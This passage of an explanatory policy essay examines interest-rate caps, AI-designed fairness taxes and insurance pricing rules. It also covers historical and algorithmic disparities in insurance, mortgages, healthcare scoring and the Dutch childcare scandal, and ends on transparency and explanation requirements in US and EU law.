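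A source with less at stake also found that credit shrank. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared the riskiest tenth of borrowers in Illinois, North Dakota and South Dakota with similar people in states without new caps. Liberty Street Economics' *The Unintended Effects of Interest Rate Caps* (2026) reports that five quarters after a cap, these borrowers' debts were about $2,000 lower than they would otherwise have been. The share of accounts at least 90 days overdue did not fall, although the estimates are imprecise, so there is no clear evidence that less debt helped these borrowers by reducing missed payments.

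The most detailed evidence comes from Chile, which cut its interest rate cap on loans below $8,000 by about 20 percentage points between 2013 and 2015. Cuesta and Sepúlveda (2021), in *Price Regulation in Credit Markets*, found that interest rates on new loans fell by 9%, while the number of loans fell by 19% overall and by 24% among risky borrowers. Lenders made about 151,000 fewer loans a year, and the people who still got one saved an average of $3.26 a month. Madeira (2019) estimated that the law shut out 9.7% of borrowers.

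Cuesta and Sepúlveda then estimated what credit was worth to each borrower and concluded that consumers lost the equivalent of 3.5% of average income. The version they released seven months later, *Price Regulation in Credit Markets* (September 2021), put the loss at 2.5%. It also reversed the important finding that the cap did harm even under a monopoly, and concluded instead that the cap raises welfare in a market with less competition. The drop in lending is a measured fact, but the estimate of overall harm depends heavily on the model.

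Exemptions can soften a cap's effects. When Kenya limited bank lending rates in 2016, it exempted M-Shwari, a phone-based lending service. According to *Interest rate caps, competition, and strategic borrowing*, the exemption preserved credit for high-risk borrowers, and a uniform cap would have ended it.

### How limits on individual prices can misfire

Recent theory helps explain why the same kind of rule helps in one market and hurts in another. A monopolist uses personal data to charge each customer as much as possible, while competing sellers may use it to undercut each other for the customers most likely to switch. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Algorithmic Pricing and Regulation* (2026) builds a model of regulation on that difference. A limit on individual prices protects customers from a monopolist, but it can remove a reason for rivals to compete. The British ban could have had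 that effect, since it ended the cheap offers insurers used to win customers, but the small fall in motor premiums suggests that it did not, at least in that market.

A rule against discrimination can also benefit people it was not meant to help. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (Strack and Yang, 2025) studies a single seller that knows the most each customer would pay. The law requires the seller to offer two groups the same range of prices whenever the groups cost the same to serve.

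Suppose each group has two customers, and each customer costs $400 to cover. In the poorer group, one would pay up to $450 and the other up to $600. In the richer group, one would pay up to $700 and the other up to $1,000. The seller's best plan is to pair customers across the groups. It offers $600 to the customers willing to pay $600 and $700, and both buy. It offers $1,000 to the customers willing to pay $450 and $1,000, and only the richer one buys. The seller has obeyed the law, because each group was offered one price of $600 and one of $1,000. But the poorest customer goes without cover despite being willing to pay more than it costs, and the only customer who pays less than they were willing to is in the richer group.

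Strack and Yang also consider a stricter rule, under which both groups must buy equally often and pay the same prices when they do. This is close to demand fairness, the criterion behind the fairness tax. In their model, the rule benefits the group willing to pay more and harms the other. The group willing to pay more may be richer, as it is here, or it may have no alternatives. A legislature would need to know which is true before it could say whom the rule protects.

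A uniform price is not always the best way to regulate a monopolist that has a lot of data on its customers. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) compares a uniform price with letting the firm charge each customer the most they would pay and returning money to consumers as a lump sum. It finds that the better policy depends on how severe adverse selection is.

### Simple rules against learned ones

The best argument for a learned rule is its precision. Cuesta and Sepúlveda call most interest-rate regulation "strikingly simple" compared with the way banks price risk. In the first version of their paper, a cap that rose with the borrower's risk reduced the average loss from regulation by 27%. People can write such a cap without an AI, though a politician would have to explain why the law lets lenders charge the most to borrowers in the weakest position. The gain from learning also varies by market.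 In simulations by Thibodeau and colleagues, the plain linear tax was as fair as the learned one in insurance. In credit, the learned tax was fairer but left more people without loans, which is the main complaint against caps.

Simple rules are easier to challenge when they govern something a customer can see. A British driver who suspects price walking can ask the same insurer for a quote as a new customer. After Montana repealed its ban on pricing by sex, researchers could see the effect just by collecting quotes. Consumer Federation of America's *Montana Auto Insurers Often Charge Women More Since State Repealed Ban* (2022) reports that two of the four insurers tested charged women more, one charged men more and one charged both the same. Nobody could check a firm's fairness tax this way. But simple rules lose this advantage when proxies are involved. The female builder charged £690, for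 example, could not find out why from any number of quotes.

People are slow to update the rules they write. Liberty Street Economics traces the 36% limit to a reform campaign in the early twentieth century, when the Russell Sage Foundation, a charity, recommended a cap of 3.5% a month. Lenders' costs have changed a great deal since then, but the limit has hardly moved. Some countries avoid this problem with a formula that adjusts the cap without a new law or any AI. Germany and Italy set their caps at a margin above the average interest rate, and Kenya tied its cap to the central bank's rate.

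An AI could redesign a rule much faster than a legislature, but it could not gather evidence of the rule's effects any faster. The FCA published its final study of price walking in September 2020, brought in the ban 16 months later and reported on its effects in 2025. A replacement rule learned by an AI would have needed the same years of renewals before anyone could tell whether it worked.

Firms will try to game either kind of rule. Brand cycling exploits the words "equivalent new customer", much as splitting into subsidiaries would exploit the fairness tax. A planner trained in MarketSim would miss brand cycling for the same reason it would miss the slow phone line. Supervisors who enforce one short rule for years at least learn the tricks firms use to get around it. A useful middle course is for people to write the rule and for the regulator to test whether simulated firms can exploit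 it before it takes effect.

The evidence so far favours a simple rule where the harm is visible and the rule targets it directly, as the British ban does. It gives the least support to a flat interest-rate cap in a competitive market. Beyond that, the choice between the three positions depends on four questions of fact. The first is whether automated rules already in use have narrowed or widened the gaps between groups. If they have widened them, the promise of better design is much less convincing. The second is whether publishing a rule's objective, code or reasons lets outsiders find its faults, since much of the case for a public planner depends on this. The third is whether experts and officials catch a bad rule before it does harm or mostly approve what they are shown. The fourth is whether the people who pay the prices, or who go without, can get a rule changed once it has gone wrong.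 Supporters of simple rules believe that people have a better chance of doing so when the rule is short.

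## Whether automated rules have widened disparities

Automated rules have widened the gaps between groups in some programmes and narrowed them in others. The reasons matter more than the number of programmes with each outcome. A scoring rule can fail because of its data, its target (the quantity it predicts), its variables, or how people use the result.

Suppose officials in the town want to give flood defences to the households that need them most. If half the valley's flood records are missing, the data are at fault. If officials rank households by past insurance claims, the target is wrong, because uninsured households never claim. If they rank by ethnicity, the variable is wrong. If the ranking is sound but an insurer uses it to cancel policies, the problem is the insurer's use of it.

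### Life insurance priced by race

Insurers set unequal rules long before they had computers. In March 1881, the American insurer Prudential announced that Black adults' life policies would pay a third less than white adults' for the same weekly premium, according to The Living Library's *How Insurance Companies Used Bad Science to Discriminate*. It kept Black children's benefits the same but added five cents to their weekly premium. The company cited higher death rates among Black Americans.

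The insurer's actuaries had estimated that insuring a Black person's life carried 50% more risk than insuring a white person's. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Book Review* explains that raising the premium by half has the same effect on the price per dollar of cover as cutting the benefit by a third. These prices were fair in the narrow actuarial sense that they followed expected cost. But the cost was high because discrimination had pushed Black Americans into dangerous jobs and poor housing, so people already harmed by discrimination also had to pay more for insurance because of it.

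Even if the death rates were accurate, race was the wrong variable to use. It stood in for work and living conditions, so a Black clerk paid for the risks of a Black miner. According to the legal scholar Mary Heen, many of the policies were small and sold door to door so that poor families could afford a burial. Prudential acknowledged pricing by race in 2000 but said it had stopped in the 1950s, according to Insurance Journal's *RACIAL DISCRIMINATION ALLEGATIONS* (2000).

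### The mortgage maps of the 1930s

During the Depression, the US government set up the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) to refinance mortgages. In the late 1930s it graded neighbourhoods in 239 urban areas by lending risk and coloured those it rated riskiest red. *The HOLC Maps*, by Fishback, Lavoice and colleagues, concludes that the grades recorded how property professionals saw risk at the time, and that race, income and housing quality all shaped their view.

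Researchers dispute how much harm the maps did. In *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder compared neighbourhoods on either side of the maps' boundaries, adjusting statistically for differences that predated the maps. They found that the maps lowered home ownership, house values and rents in later decades and increased segregation. HOLC mapped only cities above a certain population, and a comparison of cities just above and just below that cutoff gave broadly similar results.

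In *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021) blame redlining on the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured mortgages, rather than on HOLC. The FHA had refused from the start to insure loans in the poor urban neighbourhoods where most Black city-dwellers lived. It used its own block-by-block data, and the pattern of loans it insured hardly changed after HOLC drew the maps. HOLC, by contrast, lent widely in those neighbourhoods. According to *Governing*, the study covers more than 16,000 loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro, including every loan HOLC made there between 1933 and 1936.

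These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fishback and colleagues studied two federal programmes and private lenders may have behaved differently. The Metropole's *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story* (2023) argues that the board overseeing HOLC spread the method by running mapping workshops with several hundred institutions. The effect of the maps remains uncertain, but the FHA's exclusion is not in doubt. The FHA is also the more instructive case for rule design because it turned neighbourhood data into a national eligibility rule. Both its choice of variables and its use of them were therefore at fault, as creditworthy families lost access to insured loans because of where they lived.

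### Spending as a stand-in for sickness

A scoring tool that left race out still put Black patients at a disadvantage. American hospitals and insurers use scoring software to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared one tool's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

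The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

1. The programme was looking for patients with the greatest health needs, but the manufacturer trained the software to predict next year's medical spending, which is easy to find in insurance claims.
2. Black patients generated less spending than white patients who were equally ill. With the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poverty, distance and mistrust of doctors can all keep people from getting care.
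3. The software predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.
4. Two patients with the same score therefore had about the same expected spending, and a Black patient had to be sicker to reach it.

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending on a white patient and $1,600 on a Black patient. A score that represents $8,000 of predicted spending then describes a white patient with four conditions or a Black patient with five. Predicting spending more accurately would not help, because spending is the wrong measure of how sick a patient is.

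To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
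| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled, and the model became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money might still prefer the first row, so the choice of target depends partly on what the hospital wants to achieve.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with spending reduced the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues also report that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% comes from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold.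 The simulation measures the size of the bias, and the table is a better guide to what a new target achieves.

### Paying insurers by diagnosis

Medicare Advantage, through which private insurers cover older and disabled Americans, uses a public formula to set payments to insurers. This makes the formula closer to an AI-designed pricing rule than the hospital's software, which ranked patients. As American Action Forum's *2027 Rate Reset* (2026) explains, the government sets a benchmark for each county, then scales it up or down by each member's risk score, which depends largely on recorded diagnoses. Without some form of risk adjustment, insurers would lose money on sick members and try to avoid them.

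As a simplified example, suppose the benchmark is $12,000 a year and a member's score is 1.0. If the insurer adds a diagnosis worth 0.3, the payment it receives rises to $15,600, whether or not anyone treats the illness. The insurer can find such diagnoses by searching old medical records. An "unlinked chart review record" is a diagnosis that an insurer submits with no appointment attached.

The government corrects for this by cutting all scores by the same percentage. For 2027 the cut is again 5.9%, the legal minimum, according to Becker's *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*. A uniform cut penalises insurers that don't inflate their scores. If two insurers have equally sick members and one inflates its scores by 12%, that insurer receives about 105% of the right amount, while its honest rival receives 94%.

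The formula can also underpay for groups whose illnesses go unrecorded. Suppose two members have diabetes and heart failure, but one rarely sees a doctor and has neither illness on record. The formula pays the insurer as if that member were healthy, though the insurer may face a very large bill later. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to avoid places where many people lack regular care.

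When Black members have diagnoses on record, the formula can instead overpay insurers for them. The government fits the formula to past spending in traditional Medicare. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients cost $1,144 a year less than white patients with the same illnesses. If traditional Medicare has a similar gap, insurers receive more for these members than they will spend on them. This makes the members profitable to enrol but gives nobody a reason to improve their care.

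In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2026) proposed to stop counting unlinked chart reviews starting in 2027. CMS expected the change to reduce payments by more than $7 billion, according to the American Action Forum. The think tank objected that new members often arrive without usable records, so insurers would have to screen them or take on more risk.

CMS made its final decision on 6 April. According to its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), the agency adopted the exclusion except for people who switch insurers. This exception reduces the average cut in payments from 1.78% to 1.53%. CMS also dropped its plan to refit the formula to diagnoses from 2023 and spending from 2024, so payments in 2027 will still depend on patterns from 2018 and 2019. Overall, payments to insurers will rise by 2.48%, or more than $13 billion, rather than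 the 0.09% CMS had proposed.

The main fault here is in how diagnoses are used. They predict cost reasonably well until an insurer's income depends on recording them, when the payments start to corrupt the data. The problem was corrected slowly and only in part, even though officials understood it and the formula was public.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A government can also do harm with a score that it uses only to choose which claims to check. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to rank claims for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be wrong, and officials examined the highest-ranked claims by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

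For years, the authority demanded the whole benefit back from parents who, when checked, could not prove that they had paid their own share of the fees. A family that had received €9,000 and could not document a payment of €300 might owe all of it. The authority made wrongful demands of tens of thousands of parents, and many fell deep into debt.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Entitlement depended on lawful residence, which officials could have checked directly. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. A parliamentary committee had concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it criticised ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

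The variable and the use were both at fault, but the model caused only part of the scandal. People wrote and enforced the all-or-nothing repayment rule, and many of the worst cases came from officials' investigations of whole childcare agencies. The same rule would still have ruined families if the checks had been random, but the model made foreign nationals more likely to be among them.

### Accurate prices, wider gaps

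Many American insurers set car insurance prices partly by using credit-based insurance scores, which predict claims from a customer's credit history. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2007 that the scores did predict claims. Adding them raised average predicted risk by 10% for Black drivers and 4.2% for Hispanic drivers, and lowered it for white drivers.

The Commission tested whether the scores were only a proxy for race, ethnicity and income by estimating their effect again with controls for those traits. The increase for Black drivers fell from 10% to 8.9%, so about a tenth of it came from the scores standing in for those traits. If the scores had been only a proxy, their effect would have disappeared. The Commission could not build a score that predicted as well with smaller gaps between groups. Whether the scores are at fault therefore depends on whether fairness means equal prices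 for equal risk, which they largely achieve, or equal average prices across groups, which they do not.

More powerful models can widen price gaps. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared traditional statistics with machine learning for predicting default on US mortgages. Machine learning predicted default better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the improvement, and the gaps in interest rates grew in the researchers' model of the lending market.

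"Predictably Unequal?" distinguishes two possible causes of wider disparities. One is triangulation, in which the model infers race from the variables it is permitted to use. The other is flexibility, the model's ability to fit a curve where older statistical methods fit a straight line.

| Credit score | True default rate | Straight-line prediction | Flexible prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12% | 10.5% | 12% |
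| 700 | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| 800 | 3% | 1.5% | 3% |

The flexible model predicts everyone's risk accurately. But it raises prices for borrowers with credit scores of 600 and sharply lowers them for those at 700, so a group with many members at 600 fares worse relative to others even though the model does not use race. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the change to the model's flexibility, so banning proxies for race would do little to prevent it.

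Better prediction could slightly narrow the gap in refusals even if it widens the gap in prices. A regulator who cared most about fair access might therefore welcome a model that one who cared about equal prices would reject.

Credit scores are also noisier for borrowers with short or patchy credit histories, who are more often poor or from a minority group. Blattner and Nelson, in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), trace most of that noise to the credit records rather than to how the scoring models use them. A better model cannot supply the information those records lack.

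Language models can bring back the older problem of treating applicants differently because of their race. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) describes an experiment at Lehigh University in which commercial models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Instructing the models to avoid bias largely removed the gap. The models are now old, and the researchers gave them each applicant's race, which a lender would normally withhold. Still, an agency that uses a language model to draft a lending rule should test the draft for racial bias.

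### Where automation narrowed the gap

The best evidence in automation's favour also comes from American mortgages. In the 1990s, Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, introduced software that recommended which loans to accept. Gates, Waldron and Zorn tested it on nearly 1,000 loans from an affordable-housing programme (*Automated Underwriting*, 2003). Human underwriters had already judged these loans, and the researchers knew which borrowers had later fallen behind on payments.

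The underwriters had accepted 52% of the loans. The 1995 version of the software accepted 45%, and the 2000 version accepted 87%. When the underwriters and the 1995 version disagreed, the software was usually right. Loans that only the software accepted became seriously overdue at a fifth of the average rate, while loans that only the underwriters accepted did so at 1.75 times the average rate. In a larger set of applications from 2002, the 1995 version accepted about 52% of those from low- and moderate-income households, and the 2002 version accepted 83%. Gates and colleagues also cite earlier work in which acceptance rates rose particularly for minority families.

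All three researchers worked for Freddie Mac, and their data end before the mortgage crash of 2007 and 2008. Part of the increase may reflect a greater willingness to take risks. But the comparison of the same loans is hard to dismiss, because the underwriters had marked as doubtful many loans that borrowers went on to repay, and the software rated many of those loans as safe.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, studied applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. After the researchers accounted for credit scores, debts, loan size and the recommendations of race-blind government software, the gap with white applicants was 2 percentage points for Black applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A well-known study of the early 1990s had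 found gaps of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

Some of the remaining gap probably reflects risks missing from the data, because the gap was close to zero at the least strict lenders. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the improvement to better compliance with fair-lending law, so it cannot all be due to automation. They also found no clear sign that online lenders treated applicants more equally than other lenders did. Dimova's findings in *The Case of Missing Mortgages* are less reassuring, because race still plays a considerable part in refusals after accounting for credit scores, debts and the type of underwriting software.

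The larger gap remains in either case, because Black applicants' credit scores were more than 40 points lower on average and race-blind software carries that difference into its decisions. Automation seems to have reduced unequal treatment of similar applicants, but it has done much less about the differences in applicants' circumstances.

The evidence on interest rates is mixed. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) examines loans on which the government or a government-backed company carries the risk of default. Two borrowers in the same official risk class should cost the lender the same, so a difference in their rates needs another explanation. Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates than others in the same class, which cost them over $450 million a year in total.

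Online lenders did not eliminate the difference. Their gaps were similar to other lenders' on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. The 2019 version by Bartlett and colleagues had been more favourable to online lenders, finding no discrimination in their approvals and about 40% less in their pricing than in other lenders'. According to Fortune (2019), Bartlett attributes the gap to lenders' software inferring who is unlikely to shop around. If he is right, the problem is that the software is built to predict the price a borrower will accept. Allstate's plan in Maryland worked in much the same way.

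The size of the gap is also uncertain. The 2019 version put it at 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on loans to buy a home, or about $158 a year on a $200,000 loan. Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained gaps of only 1 to 2 basis points, or $1 to $2 a month, in the 2018 and 2019 data.

*Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality* (Rahman, 2024) is especially relevant to regulators because it examines a change to a rule inside an automated system. A major underwriting system had restricted the automated assessment of some applicants because their data were poor. When it dropped the restriction, more people got mortgages and credit risk did not noticeably rise. The change accounted for 26% of the increase in approval rates. The restriction had kept out borrowers who could repay, even though it seemed a sensible precaution.

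### From scoring people to designing rules

The hospital's software and the mortgage systems both left out race, so leaving it out does not explain why the mortgage systems had better results. The choice of what to predict mattered more. The mortgage software predicted default, which is what the lender needed to know, while the hospital's software predicted spending, although the programme was meant to find illness. The alternative also mattered, because the mortgage systems replaced underwriters who had predicted default less accurately and, in the early 1990s, had treated similar applicants unequally. The stakes mattered as well, because an applicant refused by one lender can apply to another, while Dutch families had only one tax authority to deal with.

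Most of these cases are about decisions on individuals, and only some of their lessons apply to designing rules. The lesson about targets applies best, because a planner that sets a fairness tax also needs a measurable goal. Profit after tax was as convenient a goal for the simulation as spending was for the hospital. The Medicare case applies almost as well. Insurers there rewrote the records that determined their payments, and a fairness tax would give insurers similar reasons to change how they classify customers' incomes.

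The finding that software narrowed disparities in mortgage lending applies least to AI-designed rules, because the software did so by replacing thousands of separate human judgements with one standard. A price cap or an age band is already one standard, whether a person or an AI writes it.

Errors in a rule are also harder to detect. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare nearly 50,000 patients scored by the same software, whereas a regulator with one pricing rule has only one market to observe. The hospital's bias showed up only when researchers compared patients' scores with their health, because the software treated both groups alike on spending, the measure it used. A regulator checking an AI-designed tax would likewise need figures that the planner did not optimise, such as how much each income group paid and how many of its members went without cover.

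## Whether transparency requirements reveal what matters

Figures on what each income group paid, and on how many people went without cover, help outsiders only if somebody publishes them. Thibodeau and colleagues urge later researchers to make transparency a priority. But people use that word for at least five kinds of disclosure, each suited to a different reader.

| Disclosure | Who can use it | What it leaves hidden |
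|---|---|---|
| The use of AI | Journalists, lawyers and officials deciding where to look harder | Everything the AI did |
| The objective and the data | Economists and legislators | Whether the rule achieves the objective |
| The rule itself | The firms that must follow it | Why it has those numbers, and who gains |
| The reasons for one person's price | That customer | Whether other customers get the same treatment |
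| The results by group | Regulators, researchers and campaigners | What caused them, and mistakes about individuals |

A regulator could publish its rule in full and fairly call it transparent, but a household would still not know why its premium had risen.

### What the tax brackets leave out

Thibodeau and colleagues call their learned tax "both transparent and easily interpretable". That description fits the rule itself, because any insurer that knows its fairness score can look up its tax rate.

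Some rates reflect how simulated firms behaved, while the rates for brackets with no simulated firms stayed near the linear schedule. Both kinds look the same on a chart, so a legislator cannot tell which rates are findings and which are assumptions. Publishing the number of simulated firms in each bracket would be an easy fix.

The brackets also don't show who gains. A reader needs the formula to see that the planner gave no weight to tax revenue, and the results by group to see who lost access to loans. The researchers promised to release their code only after the paper was accepted. Without it, a reader could criticise the formula but could not rerun the market with a better one.

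Giving customers the reasons for their individual prices would not reveal the tax's effect. Suppose an insurer narrows its gap and reaches a lower tax rate by raising a middle-income household's premium, though nothing about the household has changed. A letter listing the household's age, address and past claims could accurately describe how the insurer calculates premiums and still leave out the cause of the increase.

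### A readable copy of an unreadable rule

A planner that changes its rule every month has no single schedule to publish. Its policy is a neural network, which turns the state of the market into a decision through thousands of small calculations. Researchers can approximate such a network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. They run the network on many situations, record its decisions, and fit a tree to them. The tree's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the network.

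A tree with high fidelity can still mislead. Suppose a network controls the permitted price gap in the town of 200 households. In 95 of 100 simulated months it sets the gap at $200, and everyone has cover. In the other five it sets the gap at $300, and the poorer half of the valley drops its cover. The simplest tree has one line, "set the gap at $200", and its fidelity is 95%. Anyone who read only the tree would conclude that the policy keeps every household insured.

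A regulator could weight each disagreement by the number of households it affects, which would immediately reveal this tree's flaws. It could also grow a larger tree, but one with thousands of branches is hardly easier to read than the network. The choice of test cases also matters, because a tree fitted to ordinary months may do much worse after a flood. Even a fidelity of 100% would show only that the tree copies the network, including the network's mistakes.

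A simpler solution is to adopt the tree as the rule and retire the network. It then no longer matters how closely the tree matches the network. The tree may perform a little worse, but the regulator can measure that loss in simulation and let legislators decide whether readability is worth it. This is probably the better course for a rule with legal force, since firms and customers can hold the regulator to the published text.

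### Explanations that satisfy without justifying

Even a perfect description of a rule does not show that the rule is a good one. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Solon Barocas argue this in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They distinguish models that people cannot follow from models that people can follow but whose patterns make no intuitive sense. Explaining a model solves only the first problem.

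The time an applicant takes to fill in an online form can help predict default. A lender could disclose that clearly, and nobody would know whether it was a fair reason to charge more. Conversely, a familiar reason, such as a short time in the same job, may sound so sensible that nobody asks whether it is a proxy for something else. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document the choices they made while building a model. For the fairness tax, such a record would explain why the penalty for leaving the linear schedule was ten times stronger in insurance than in credit.

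Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, asked whether a regulator should require lenders to use a simple model or allow one too complex to read in full and check a short summary of it. They compared the approaches using the credit records of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. Each record contained 518 variables. The simulated lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%.

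The summary covered only five variables. The regulator measured how strongly the lender's scores moved with each one and told the lender how strong each link had to be. A general summary used the variables that best predicted repayment, such as a history of late payments. A targeted summary used those that best distinguished minority from majority borrowers, such as the average credit limit on their cards.

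| Lender's model | Approval gap, percentage points | Gap in predicted repayment, percentage points | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, unchecked | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Simple, five variables | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted summary | About 0 | 4.0 | 0.103 |

The targeted summary almost closed the gap in approvals, and the model still predicted better than the simple one. Blattner and colleagues prove, within their theoretical model, that requiring simple models is worthwhile only when the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe simply than the regulator's disagreement with the lender.

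This is strong evidence against requiring every lender's model to be simple enough to read, but it is weaker for prices than for approvals. Under the targeted summary, minority borrowers' predicted chance of repaying was still 4 points lower on average, so a lender that set interest rates by score would charge them more. When the regulator chose the simple model itself, the gap was slightly smaller, at 3.5 points, but the predictions were worse. The simulated lender's only objective was also accuracy, while a real lender with other aims could conceal them in the other 513 variables.

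The finding also suggests that legislators should ask an AI planner to explain where its goal might differ from theirs. For the fairness tax, a page on profits, prices and people without cover would be more useful than a faithful summary of all 20 rates.

### Testing prices instead of inputs

Fair-lending law has traditionally examined the inputs to a price. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, argues that examining inputs no longer works once software sets the price. She took data from Boston mortgage applications, removed each applicant's age, and had software predict from the rest whether the applicant was older than the local median. Given one applicant above the median and one below it, chosen at random, the software correctly identified the older one 84% of the time. For marital status the figure was 90%. A lender could therefore publish an honest list of inputs that omitted age while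 its model effectively used age by inferring it from the other inputs.

Allowing only regulator-approved inputs does not solve the problem, because traditional inputs can act as proxies too, and predictions get worse without the newer ones. Gillis also warns that this restriction could entrench disadvantage by keeping out information that would help people whom lenders have long excluded.

She would have regulators test the prices that come out:

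1. The lender chooses its data and its pricing rule.
2. The regulator applies that rule to a set of hypothetical borrowers.
3. The regulator checks whether similar borrowers from different groups would pay the same, or whether the rule would widen the gaps that already exist.

Software can price people who have never applied, so all of this can happen before the first loan. *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) points out that the method also makes lenders easier to compare. The method does not determine who counts as similar, which Gillis treats as a question of values.

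A regulator's own rule is harder to test this way. A lender's software returns a price for any borrower, but a rule such as a tax affects prices only after firms have responded to it. Results published before adoption would have to come from a simulation, and the regulator would need to publish updated results once customers had paid prices set under the rule.

Actuaries object that a difference in average prices proves nothing if the groups' costs differ. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that largely meets this objection. If a lender prices risk accurately, its loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. A group whose loans earn unusually high profits is probably paying too much for its risk.

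They applied the test to 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019 without using race or gender. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, so women were paying too much relative to men. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, so Black borrowers received comparatively favourable prices. A table of average interest rates would probably have suggested the opposite, because the platform aimed for higher returns on loans to Black borrowers, whom it rated as riskier.

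This happened because the available data overstated women's risk and understated Black borrowers' risk. Adding gender and race to the model would correct both errors, but fair-lending law forbids it. Disclosure can therefore reveal a fault that the lender is not allowed to fix in the most direct way.

Another objection is that firms usually do not know their customers' race, and guesses based on names and addresses are sometimes wrong. Coots and colleagues had to rely on such guesses. They got similar results with a different way of assigning people to groups, which is reassuring but does not rule out an error common to both methods.

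In insurance, the equivalent test compares the claims an insurer pays with the premiums it collects. In the town, premiums of $400 on the hill and $800 in the valley would pass because claims equal premiums in both districts, but 50 valley households would have no cover. Everybody would be insured at premiums of $500 and $700, but those premiums would fail the test because claims would be 80% of premiums on the hill and 114% in the valley. A regulator that adopts this test in effect defines fairness as equal price for equal risk. To show who has been priced out, it must also publish how many people in each group have no cover.

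### What the law requires now

*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes how American lenders must explain a refusal. The reasons must be specific and accurate, but the lender need not explain how each one affected the result. One accepted method is to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. An applicant who scored 10 points for time in a job, where the average was 30, would learn that her short employment record had counted against her, but not how many more years she needed.

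Congress wanted adverse action notices to teach applicants how to improve their credit and to discourage discrimination. An executive at one lender argued that the notices make developers consider whether they would be comfortable telling the public what their model relies on. Some analysts think the notices rarely help consumers. Regulation B requires them mainly for refusals, so a borrower who accepts a counter-offer at a higher interest rate gets no statement of reasons under it.

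European law gives individuals a stronger right to an explanation. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The agency must then give the customer an explanation, rather than leave this to a lender that has not seen the model.

A case from Austria tested what such an explanation must contain. A woman could not get a phone contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency gave her information suggesting her credit was very good. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, an expert in Vienna thought that to check the agency's account, she would need the formula, the value given to each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

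The court ruled in February 2025 that she could demand a plain, concise explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, because most people could not understand it. This is sensible, but customers often can't verify an explanation that is short enough for them to follow, so somebody with access to the model still has to check that it is true.

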